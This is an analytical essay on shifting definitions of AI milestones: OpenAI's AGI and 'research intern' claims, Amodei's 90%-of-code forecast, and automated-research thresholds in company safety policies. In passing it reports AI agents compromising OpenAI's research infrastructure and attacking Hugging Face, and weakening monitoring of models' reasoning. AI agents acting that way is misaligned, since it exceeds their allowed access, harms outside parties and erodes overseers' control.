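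The reply is strong against Walsh, since an adult mind that fails at a few childish tasks still has some generality. It is much weaker as a defence of OpenAI. Older standards also included Gubrud's, which required AGI to be able to replace the human brain in almost any operation, and Astra doesn't meet that. More importantly, OpenAI itself chose the requirement about most economically valuable work in 2018 and used it in its contract with Microsoft for years, so critics who hold the company to it aren't moving the goalposts.

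### Statements after the launch

Unlike Huang, OpenAI did not drop Brockman's hedges that weekend. On 6 September, the day of Huang's post, the company published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to The Next Web, he argued that no laboratory's alignment and monitoring work was good enough to justify much more scaling at full speed, and he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. Altman reposted the essay and called it important.

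Pachocki's essay and Brockman's remark are compatible, since someone can believe AGI has arrived and want to slow down because of it. But a company that took its declaration seriously would have had to explain what should change now that AGI existed, and Brockman's "spiritual concept" required no such explanation. On the same day, OpenAI announced that it had reached a narrower goal, the automated research intern, for which it had set a deadline almost a year earlier.

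## OpenAI's automated research intern: what was promised and what was delivered

Unlike AGI, the automated research intern had a deadline, and OpenAI reported on it when the deadline came. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a blog post of 6 September about how its researchers use AI agents, the company wrote that, "according to our measurements," it had reached the goal it announced the previous autumn. The post contains far more detail than AI companies usually publish about their internal work, so outsiders can compare the claim with at least some of the evidence.

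### How the definition of the intern developed

On its livestream of 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the intern in two ways. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said the company was planning for "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers". Altman then called the goal "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant", which he thought plausible by September 2026. He added that OpenAI had "set goals and missed them miserably before". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported that Altman wrote in a summary on X that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

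Neither man explained what would count as intern-level. Pachocki suggested thinking about progress in terms of how long a person would need to do the tasks a model can do. He put this at about five hours for the models of the time, but didn't say how many hours an automated intern would have to reach.

In *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, a March 2026 article for MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2026) reported that OpenAI planned "an autonomous AI research intern" that could take on a small number of specific research problems by itself. In the interview, Pachocki described a system that people could give tasks "that would take a person a few days".

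In April a podcast host asked Pachocki how he would know that the intern had arrived. He answered that an intern differs from a full researcher in how long it can work autonomously and how specific its task has to be, according to The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. The transcript by CEO Interviews has "mostly autonomously", which would allow for some help. He didn't expect any system that year to be able to act on an instruction like "Go solve alignment". It would need something more specific, such as an idea for improving a model or a request to run an evaluation differently. His answer didn't include a threshold.

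OpenAI published its full definition in September, together with the result. It defined a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

| Part | October 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Research assistance at an intern's level | Tasks that would take a person a few days | Research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days |
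| Independence | Not specified | "Autonomous", with people setting the goals | "Under human direction" |
| Scope | Helping OpenAI's own researchers | A small number of specific problems | Well-defined tasks |
| Measure | Whether it meaningfully speeds up researchers | Length of task, with no success rate | Length of task, with no success rate |
| Judge | Not specified | Not specified | OpenAI |
| Date | September 2026 | September 2026 | Reached by 6 September 2026 |

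The September definition mostly clarifies what Altman promised in October. Interns and assistants both have supervisors, so "under human direction" does not weaken that promise. The restriction to well-defined tasks was also public by April, five months before OpenAI announced the result.

OpenAI required less independence than it had in March. A system that needed correcting every hour could work under human direction, but it would not be autonomous. How much this change counts against OpenAI depends on whether "autonomous" was OpenAI's word or Heaven's. Heaven's article puts the phrase in quotation marks and attributes the plan to OpenAI. In the article, Pachocki talks about delegation and says that "you still want people in charge".

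One part of the definition became stricter, because "a skilled researcher" is a harder standard than "a person". A task that takes a skilled researcher three days might take an ordinary person a month.

The most important change is from measuring how much faster researchers work to measuring what the system can do. In October, Pachocki wanted interns that would make OpenAI's researchers meaningfully faster. The September definition only requires the system to be able to do certain tasks. A system could meet it and still slow researchers down, if checking its work took them longer than doing the work themselves. OpenAI did write that its findings fit an impression "many of us have internally" that agents are meaningfully accelerating research. But that impression is staff opinion, and most of the post's numbers don't measure whether researchers got faster.

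### Spending and running time

By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI agents a day, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 250 working days a year, that would come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively. These figures use the prices OpenAI charges customers, so its own costs are presumably lower.

Most of the growth was recent. Willison (2026), in *Research acceleration*, estimated from OpenAI's chart that the median was close to zero in February, about $50 a day in April, around $150 from June into July and roughly $600 by late August. His best guess was that staff had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, some of the increase could reflect a higher price per word rather than more work, because the dollar figure depends on both.

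The most widely reported figure is that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so the figure measures hours, not output. Kahn (2026), in Fortune's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, misread it to mean that agents were producing "more than three days of research output" for each day that people worked. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, correctly converted it to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day.

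A ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday is equivalent to about one agent running around the clock for each researcher at work, since 24 hours make three eight-hour workdays. If the total includes agent work on weekends, that agent would need to run for only 124 of the week's 168 hours. A researcher could also reach 3.1 by running four agents at once for a little over six hours each workday. OpenAI reported that a growing share of its researchers run at least four agents simultaneously, counting subagents started by other agents.

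The ratio is also an average for the whole organisation, and spending on agents is very uneven, with the 90th percentile more than ten times the median. The real distribution may be something like one researcher in ten logging 20 agent-workdays a day and the other nine logging 1.2 each. The average would still be 3.1, but nine of the ten researchers would have much less than one always-on agent.

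Running time can fall when agents improve. If a new model finishes the same jobs in half the time, and researchers don't give it more to do, the ratio drops from 3.1 to 1.55. An agent that spends all night stuck on a bug also logs the same hours as one that spends all night fixing it. A rising ratio is some evidence that agents are useful, because researchers find it worthwhile to keep more of them running, but it can't be converted into a number of extra researchers.

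Still, the ratio of total agent hours to human working hours rose quickly. It was below 1 before June 2026 and more than tripled over about the next two and a half months.

### Experiments and the kinds of work agents do

OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments. The number per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest in records going back to January 2025. OpenAI noted that this was correlated with the use of Codex, its coding agent, but also that it had much more computing power than in 2025. Researchers with more chips would probably have run more experiments even without agents. The Rundown AI made the same point and added that there was no controlled comparison with OpenAI's competitors. A comparison inside the company would be more informative. OpenAI could randomly choose which research tasks may be done with agents, then compare how long tasks take with and without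 that permission.

A project also speeds up less than the part of it that agents speed up. Suppose a project takes ten days, with six spent writing code and running experiments and four spent choosing the question and interpreting the results. If agents make the first part three times as fast, the project takes six days, which is only 1.7 times as fast overall. Even if the first part took no time, the project would take four days. OpenAI itself expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time, and it wrote that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with its usage figures.

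Epoch AI classified the agents' work and found that the largest category in January was writing code for research and infrastructure. That category had grown by August, but so had the others, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the work.

This last finding is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. Deciding to drop a failing experiment might take 20 words, while coding a new one might take 20,000. Planning would therefore be a small share of tokens even if agents did a lot of it. The better evidence that they don't is OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities, choose which ideas to follow up, and decide whether to scale, pause or release systems.

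The most convincing evidence that the agents are useful may be that OpenAI's researchers began asking their colleagues for technical help less often. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance declined in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help also fell, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had picked up the questions. Researchers apparently found the agents' help good enough to use instead, which would be odd if the agents mostly wasted their time. But fixing broken infrastructure is support work, and a company could automate all of it without automating an intern's research.

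OpenAI also published figures on what slowed its research. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. On 7 August, it restricted work on Astra because of early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. Over the next week, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads OpenAI analysed. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs and that the total fell by only about 2%.

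Experiments per person reached a record in August, even though OpenAI was limiting work on its best model that month. This was possible because the measure counts all experiments equally, regardless of size or importance, so ten small tests on an older model count for more than one large test on Astra.

### Success on the tasks researchers assign

The definition of the intern is about completing tasks, so success rates are the most relevant numbers. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify conversations between its researchers and their coding agents. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need to do them, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July in several of these groups.

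People still helped a great deal. Over the last six months of the data, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. Kahn mistakenly described these as tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours", but an agent may finish them much faster. OpenAI added that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

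The September definition includes tasks that take a few days, and OpenAI's written account is least detailed about these. Its charts break down success and intervention by task length, but the accompanying discussion gives a figure only for tasks of four to eight hours, at most one working day. The discussion doesn't include how often agents succeeded at three-day tasks or how often people had to step in.

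A rough calculation suggests that few such tasks ran without help. If a three-day task is like three one-day tasks in a row, each with a 50% chance of needing no intervention, then all three would need none one time in eight. The true figure could be higher because the days aren't independent, and an agent that starts well will often continue well. But 50% is generous, since fewer than half of successful tasks needed no intervention.

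OpenAI's count left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can change a success rate a lot. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain, the success rate without the uncertain ones is 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Research produces many uncertain outcomes because it can take weeks to find out whether an idea was any good, and longer tasks probably produce more of them.

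OpenAI also left out points on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. According to a comment under *Research acceleration*, a link to OpenAI's post on the forum LessWrong, the sample was a random 2% of conversations from January to July. If OpenAI applied the 50-session minimum to that sample, a kind of task would have needed about 2,500 sessions in the full record to appear on the chart. Tasks lasting days are presumably the rarest, so they would be the first to fall below the minimum. Another commenter asked why two of the charts sorted tasks into different length categories. The reply explained that the percentages differed because one chart averages over seven months, but it didn't explain the different categories.

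Using an AI judge is another weakness. The Center for AI Safety tried one on freelance projects, and it was far more generous than human evaluators. OpenAI's classifier had an easier job because it counted only tasks where it could find a definite outcome, such as whether code ran. OpenAI called its measurements preliminary.

The data also stop in July, five weeks before the announcement. OpenAI's newest agents may have been considerably better than the average of the previous half-year, so the intervention figure could understate the abilities of the system OpenAI called an intern. This is hard to check because OpenAI didn't say which model was the intern.

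### Whether OpenAI met the goal

OpenAI probably delivered what Altman promised in October 2025, an assistant at an intern's level. People intervened in half of the longer tasks, but human interns also need a good deal of help, and supervisors often have to correct them in the first month. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026), which is otherwise critical, concedes that the comparison with an intern holds up better than most AI marketing.

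Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Doug Downey, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who has no connection to OpenAI, told Heaven in March that people could already delegate "quite substantial coding tasks" to tools like Codex, but he was less sure that this would work in broader areas of science. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, went further, saying that GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, was better at AI research than most human interns (Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researcher Says GPT-5.6 is Better at AI Research*). If Brown was right, OpenAI met the goal before it released Astra. But he works for the company, and "better at AI research" could refer to any of the six kinds of work.

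But OpenAI's definition of an intern is easier to meet than the standard for a human one. A human research intern typically spends a summer on one project, learns from early mistakes and by the end may know more about the project than the supervisor does. OpenAI's definition requires a few days of work on a task that someone else has defined, which is part of an intern's job and arguably the easier part.

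The more serious objection is that OpenAI never published a required success rate. Its definition covers "tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days" but doesn't specify how many of them the system must complete. A system that succeeded at 80% of three-day tasks would meet the definition, but one that succeeded at 20% might too, since it can do some tasks of that length. Without a required rate, OpenAI could hardly have failed. Gear Live made a related complaint, that OpenAI had graded its own work against its own definition, using measurements that nobody outside the company could check.

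OpenAI could have made a more specific promise in October 2025, such as a system that completes at least half of a fixed set of three-day research tasks, with no more than one intervention a day, as judged by researchers from outside the company. The tasks would have involved confidential code, but the outside researchers could have signed confidentiality agreements. OpenAI had a reason to be vague in 2025, because nobody knew what the agents of 2026 would be like, and Pachocki admitted that the dates might be quite wrong. That reason mostly no longer applied by April 2026, when the podcast host asked him directly and the deadline was five months away.

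Gear Live proposes ignoring the usage figures and watching whether OpenAI releases better models faster than before. Outsiders can do this, but the pace of releases also depends on computing power and safety. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks that summer after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face, and a pause like that could delay a model even if the interns were excellent. Buying more chips could also speed up releases and make the interns look more useful than they are.

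The October goal was loose enough that OpenAI very likely met it. The September definition is more specific, which made OpenAI's claim harder to verify, and the company published too little to show that it had met that definition. OpenAI doesn't seem to have been trying to deceive anyone, since it volunteered that people intervened in most of the half-day tasks and that planning was a minimal share of what agents produced. A stronger claim would also have raised awkward questions about the self-improvement threshold in OpenAI's own safety policy.

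### The automated researcher of March 2028

The wording of the later milestone changed more. On the October 2025 livestream, Pachocki described a system capable of "autonomously delivering on larger research projects" and a "fully automated AI researcher". Altman called it "legitimate" and "true". The Decoder reported that OpenAI planned a fully autonomous researcher that could run independent projects.

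| When | What the system would do | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Deliver larger research projects | "Autonomously"; "fully automated" |
| March 2026 | Solve problems too large or complex for people, in science, business or policy | "Fully automated" |
| June 2026 | "A significant fraction of our research" | "In tandem with our own researchers" |
| September 2026 | Advance deep learning and alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend | "Under human supervision" |

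In March, OpenAI expanded the planned scope of its AI researcher to include mathematics, physics, biology and chemistry, and even business and policy dilemmas. Pachocki was more cautious about the models he had at the time. He said in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* that he trusted AI with experiments but would not let it "take the reins and design the whole thing".

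The main retreat came in June, in a plan that Altman and Pachocki published on OpenAI's website. They now believed that by March 2028 the company "may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems", working in tandem with people. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* described this as backing away from fully autonomous research. Moncarz (2026), in *Weekly links June 16th, 2026*, quoted the same sentence and called it "very scary". Both reactions make sense, since even a much smaller promise can alarm people who don't want automated research at all.

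The June version is weaker because a system could meet it while failing the old one. A system that did a third of OpenAI's research tasks, with a person checking each one, would do a significant fraction of the research in tandem with people, but it would not be a fully automated researcher on any reasonable reading.

The September wording is harder to classify. OpenAI wrote that it aims to build a researcher that "can work under human supervision". A fully autonomous system can also do that, so OpenAI may have changed only what it will permit the system to do, not the ability it requires. But if a system that can work only under supervision would also count, the goal is much weaker than October's. OpenAI hasn't said which it means.

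There is a good reason for adding supervision. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay OpenAI published the same day, the company's chief scientist wrote that the core challenge of automating AI research is to keep people "a part of the continued improvement process". He also warned that OpenAI was becoming less able to monitor its models by reading their written reasoning. If OpenAI believes this, it would be reckless to insist on full autonomy just because it had once promised it. But OpenAI could have kept its forecast separate from this precaution by saying that it still expected to build a system able to run a large project alone by March 2028, but would supervise it anyway. Outsiders could then have judged each on its merits.

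OpenAI has also begun to describe its aim as recursive self-improvement, or RSI, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Willison thinks RSI is OpenAI's "new AGI", and noticed that the September post doesn't spell out the abbreviation. OpenAI wants a law requiring it and its competitors to publicly track their progress toward RSI. Such a law would need a better definition of RSI than AGI ever had.

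On the livestream, Altman said OpenAI intended to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means". OpenAI has until then to settle the definition. It has barely started if the measure is who decides what to research. But if it keeps the June wording and measures research in running time, it has already succeeded, because agents worked 3.1 workdays for each human workday in August 2026, or about 76% of the research organisation's combined hours.

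## From lines of code to whole jobs: how coding milestones changed their unit

Lines of code, like the hours that agents run, are easy to count but a poor guide to what agents achieve. But the best-known forecast about automated coding uses them. In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. He later said this had happened. Many outsiders thought it plainly hadn't, partly because they were counting something else.

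### Five meanings of "AI does the coding"

| Unit | How to count it | How the figure can rise without more useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Share of lines suggested | Lines that AI produces, whether or not anyone keeps them | People ask for throwaway code, such as scripts they run once |
| Share of merged code | AI's lines among those that engineers merge into the company's shared codebase | The AI writes wordier code, or gets credit for lines that a person fixed |
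| Share of tasks finished end to end | Tasks that an agent completes without correction | Engineers hand over only easy tasks, or the judge is lenient |
| Share of an engineer's duties | Working time that AI has taken over | The company counts an activity as automated when AI only helps with it |
| Engineers replaced | Engineers employed, compared with how many the company would otherwise need | The company blames AI for lay-offs that had other causes |

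These figures can differ widely for the same person on the same day. Suppose an engineer has four tasks. An agent writes 900 lines for them and the engineer types 100, so AI suggested 90% of the lines. The engineer then discards 600 of the agent's lines and merges the other 300 with the 100 typed by hand, so AI wrote 75% of the merged code. The agent needed correcting on three of the tasks, so it finished only 25% of them by itself, and the company still employs the engineer.

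People often confuse the units. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* traced a claim that 80% of Anthropic's engineers had "moved to agents" to a figure about merged code. Executives can also be vague about the unit. In April 2025 Mark Zuckerberg predicted that on one project "maybe half the development is going to be done by AI" within about a year, as quoted in Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025). This could mean half the lines, half the tasks or half the hours, and an agent that wrote half the lines might save far less than half the hours.

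### Whose code the forecast covered

Amodei made his forecast on 10 March 2025, in answer to a question about jobs. He thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months", according to the transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). In twelve months, he said, it "may" be writing "essentially all of the code". His forecast put the 90% milestone between June and September 2025.

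Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant, and his later accounts differ on this. In September 2025 he put Claude's share at "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic", according to *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published that October by the AI safety group Redwood Research. He then told Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. Asked whether Claude was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, he answered "on many teams", though not uniformly. A few months later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that it had happened "at least at some places".

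If the forecast was about all software, it failed badly. When the six months were up, The Information asked Claude to grade it, and Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI generated 20–25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but better evidence supports the same conclusion. A study published in Science in January 2026 found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions it examined from US programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and a smaller share in other countries, according to *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026).

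Redwood Research estimated that AI wrote about half of Anthropic's merged code in October 2025, and around 90% on a minority of teams. With useful but unmerged code included, such as scripts that run once, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. These estimates relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic's staff. If they are right, the forecast came true on time only for some teams, or under a very broad definition of code.

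Anthropic's staff continued to give different numbers. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads its coding agent, Claude Code, put the company-wide share at "pretty much 100%", while a spokesperson told Nolan it was between 70% and 90%. The finance chief later said "90%-plus", according to TechSpot.

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report from Anthropic, gives the most precise figure. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May, fourteen months after the forecast. According to a footnote, the executives' figure of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code, and the measured figure may be too low because ordinary software tools generated some of the remaining lines. For example, if Claude wrote 82 of every 100 merged lines, software tools generated 10 and people typed 8, then Claude wrote 91% of the lines that tools didn't generate (82 of 90). On a reasonable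 count, Anthropic may therefore have reached 90% of merged code by May, but at least eight months late.

### Whether the forecast was ever about jobs

Amodei's defence is that people misunderstood him. He told Patel that they took him to mean companies would no longer need 90% of their software engineers. He then listed a series of milestones that he considers very different from each other:

- AI writes 90% of the code
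- AI writes all of it
- AI does 90% of software engineering tasks from end to end, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos
- AI does all of today's tasks
- demand for software engineers falls by 90%

He called the first of these "a very weak criterion". He also argued that when Claude writes 90% of the code, "you need just as many software engineers", and perhaps more, as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*.

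The transcript from March 2025 mostly supports him. In the same answer, he said that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, make the overall design decisions and judge whether the design was secure. He expected AI to make people more productive while they still did those things. He therefore distinguished between writing code and doing the job in his original forecast, and critics who thought the forecast had failed because Anthropic still employed engineers were wrong.

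Amodei did change the forecast's scope. "The code" could reasonably mean all software or, more charitably, Anthropic's software, but not the software of some teams. If only a few teams had reached 90%, the forecast would be false as originally worded but true as later worded, so he narrowed it, and he did so after the deadline. The complaint about misunderstanding doesn't apply to Redwood Research, which had tested the forecast on lines of code and still found it false.

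Amodei's description of the remaining work also changed. In 2025 he called the programmer's other duties "small pieces" and "little islands" that AI would eventually take over. By 2026 he called the share of code AI writes and the need for engineers "worlds apart". A listener in 2025 could easily have concluded that 90% of the code was close to the end of the process, but his later list makes it the first of five stages. He may simply have learned how much of the job was left. But the forecast would have alarmed people less if he had said at the time that the criterion was weak.

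Some of his critics also changed the unit. In *Dario Amodei*, a forum discussion of the forecast, one participant judged the forecast "False in the relevant sense" because the number of lines was not a relevant metric. Another replied that lines are a fairly natural way to measure an amount of code. The second participant was right about the wording, even though lines are a poor measure of productivity. Critics who consider a unit useless should object to the forecast for using it rather than judge the forecast by a different unit.

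Amodei's next forecast set a harder milestone than lines of code. At Davos in January 2026, he predicted that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish, according to Nolan. Soon afterwards he told Patel that end-to-end coding was one or two years away, so the two forecasts overlap only at twelve months. He deserves some credit for choosing the harder milestone, since another forecast about lines of code would have been easier to meet. But "most or all" is vague enough to cause another argument when the twelve months end in January 2027.

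### Why 90% of the lines is not 90% of the job

Suppose that writing code takes 30% of an engineer's time and AI removes 90% of that. Writing code now takes 3% of the original time, and the other 70% of the job takes as long as before. The same work therefore takes 0.70 + 0.03 = 0.73 of the original time, so AI has removed 27% of the job and output rises by a factor of 1/0.73, or about 1.37.

Even if writing code took no time, output would rise by a factor of only 1/0.70, or 1.43. This limit, known in computing as Amdahl's law, also applies to OpenAI's research projects. To increase output tenfold, AI would have to remove 90% of the whole job.

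The calculation also overstates the gain, because AI can write 90% of the lines without saving 90% of the time spent on them. Somebody still has to describe what the code should do and then check it. If this uses up a third of the time saved, or 9% of the original total, the work takes 0.82 of the original time and output rises by a factor of 1.22. Amodei made a similar estimate in early 2026, telling Patel that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier.

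Agents that test, debug and plan save an engineer much more time than agents that only write a slightly larger share of the code. The table below illustrates this with invented shares of an engineer's week and assumed time savings from AI of 90% for writing code, 70% for testing and debugging, and 50% for planning.

| Activity | Without AI | AI writes code | AI also tests and debugs | AI also plans |
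|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 30% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Testing and debugging | 30% | 30% | 9% | 9% |
| Planning and design | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Meetings and everything else | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Total time | 100% | 73% | 52% | 42% |
| Output | 1 | 1.37 | 1.92 | 2.38 |

In the last column, meetings and other work take up almost half of the remaining time, so better coding agents would add less and less. If checking the agents' work took up another 10% of the original week, output would fall back to 1.92.

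These calculations assume that each piece of work needs as much code as before, which is no longer true at Anthropic. According to the company, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If each piece of work still needed the same amount of code, and writing code had taken 30% of engineers' time, code output could have risen at most 1.43-fold. Engineers must therefore be merging much more code for each hour of other work. Some of the extra code is valuable. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job, so it didn't save four years of labour.

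Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate how much more research an eightfold increase in code implies. His simplest model is a standard one from economics, in which extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. A researcher's output is multiplied by *M* to the power *β*, where *M* is the factor by which code increases and *β* is the share of time previously spent coding. With *M* = 8, output rises by a factor of 2.83 if *β* = 0.5, or 1.87 with the 30% share used above.

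The result depends heavily on whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Using a middle value of 1.83, Kwa reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to a 4.4-fold one. People also use AI to write barely useful code that they would never have written by hand. His central estimate is still that coding agents alone multiply a researcher's output by about 2.5, although others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

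### Anthropic's figures in 2026

Anthropic is the best-documented case. Estimates of AI's effect on its work in 2026 range from under 1.2 to 8, depending on what they measure.

| What the figure measures | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 8 times the 2024 level | April–June 2026 |
| Output, by research staff's own estimates | About 4 times their output without AI | March 2026 |
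| Output per researcher, by Kwa's estimate | About 2.5 times | April–June 2026 |
| Pace at which the company's models improve, by METR's estimate | About twice the earlier pace | October 2026 |
| Total speed-up from coding models, by Amodei's estimate | 1.15–1.2 times | Early 2026 |

The low figure from early 2026 doesn't contradict the later ones, because the periods and baselines differ and Anthropic's agents improved during the year. Anthropic called the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain and thought its staff's fourfold estimate was also somewhat too high.

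METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring progress toward better models, the purpose of all this code. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on the assessment and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate of the acceleration is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, a doubling is a large effect, and much larger than Amodei's estimate at the start of the year.

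Claude has also improved when measured by finished tasks, a stricter unit. In May 2026 it succeeded without correction on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks that staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. That rate may be inflated because another copy of Claude judged the results and because engineers may avoid giving Claude work they expect it to fail at. Anthropic acknowledged that large gaps remained in Claude's ability to choose goals, the part of the job that Amodei had said in 2025 programmers would still do.

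Engineers' duties have changed more clearly than the need for engineers. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so staff now spend time building tools to monitor the agents. Junior technical positions make up a smaller share of the company's hiring than before, and hiring managers put more emphasis on judgement and less on the ability to implement someone else's design. This is some evidence that AI is replacing junior work, but a smaller share of a growing workforce can still be a larger number of people.

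Coding outside the AI companies has changed much less. Amplifying (2026), which tracks the use of coding agents, sampled 600 recent public pull requests on GitHub in August 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, and can contain one line or thousands. Of those sampled, 21% had a visible sign of an agent's work. The true share is probably higher, because programmers can use an agent without leaving a sign, but it would have to be more than four times the visible share to reach 90%.

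## Automated-research thresholds in company safety policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each defined automated AI research in the safety policies for their own models. If a model reaches a threshold in one of these policies, the company is supposed to act, for example by tightening security, publishing a safety argument or delaying a release. A company that wants to avoid those duties can therefore benefit from a more demanding definition, which keeps its models under the threshold for longer.

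### Anthropic's threshold, version by version

Since September 2023, Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Six of them changed what the company counts as dangerous autonomy or automated research. Most of the reasons in the table come from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

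| Version | What counted | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | A model that can survive and copy itself without human help | To have some threshold while it learned more about the threats |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Automating entry-level AI research, or dramatically accelerating AI progress | Faster research could outpace its ability to evaluate risks |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two abilities, as separate thresholds | To clarify which safeguards each one requires |
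| 3.0, February 2026 | Compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Part of a general rewrite, because one company can't make the whole industry safe |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Doubling the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities | Readers had found the previous wording ambiguous |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same doubling, compared with both the rate expected without AI's help and the fastest past rate | To exclude AI that only stops progress from slowing down |

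The lower of the two thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) was AI R&D-4. Anthropic summarized it as "the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work", and the full wording specified the work of a remote-only researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed this threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them.

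The current policy has no threshold for entry-level work. A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost. It also crosses the threshold if Anthropic comes to "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier rate, provided that automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

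Doubling the rate means getting two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement overall. At double the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

### How a model can meet one wording and fail another

Suppose junior researchers do 20% of the work at an AI company, and a new model can do all of their work. If the other 80% takes as long as before, research becomes at most 1.25 times as fast (1/0.80). The model meets the 2025 threshold for entry-level work but falls far short of the 2026 threshold.

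A different model might write and debug code very well but miss signs that an experiment's results are wrong. It couldn't do a junior researcher's job, so it wouldn't meet the 2025 threshold. But it would meet the 2026 threshold if senior researchers' use of it helped the company make two years of progress in one.

In its April 2026 revision, Anthropic clarified that the threshold meant doubling the rate of AI progress. The February wording could also have meant doubling the productivity of researchers, which is a very different requirement. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate of progress would mean an 81-fold improvement in a year. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years.

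Researchers would have to speed up by even more than that, because they also need computing power for experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and experimental computing power matter equally. If computing power stays the same, research output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to become nine times as productive to make algorithmic progress three times as fast. Doubling their productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.41 and overall progress by a factor of about 1.2.

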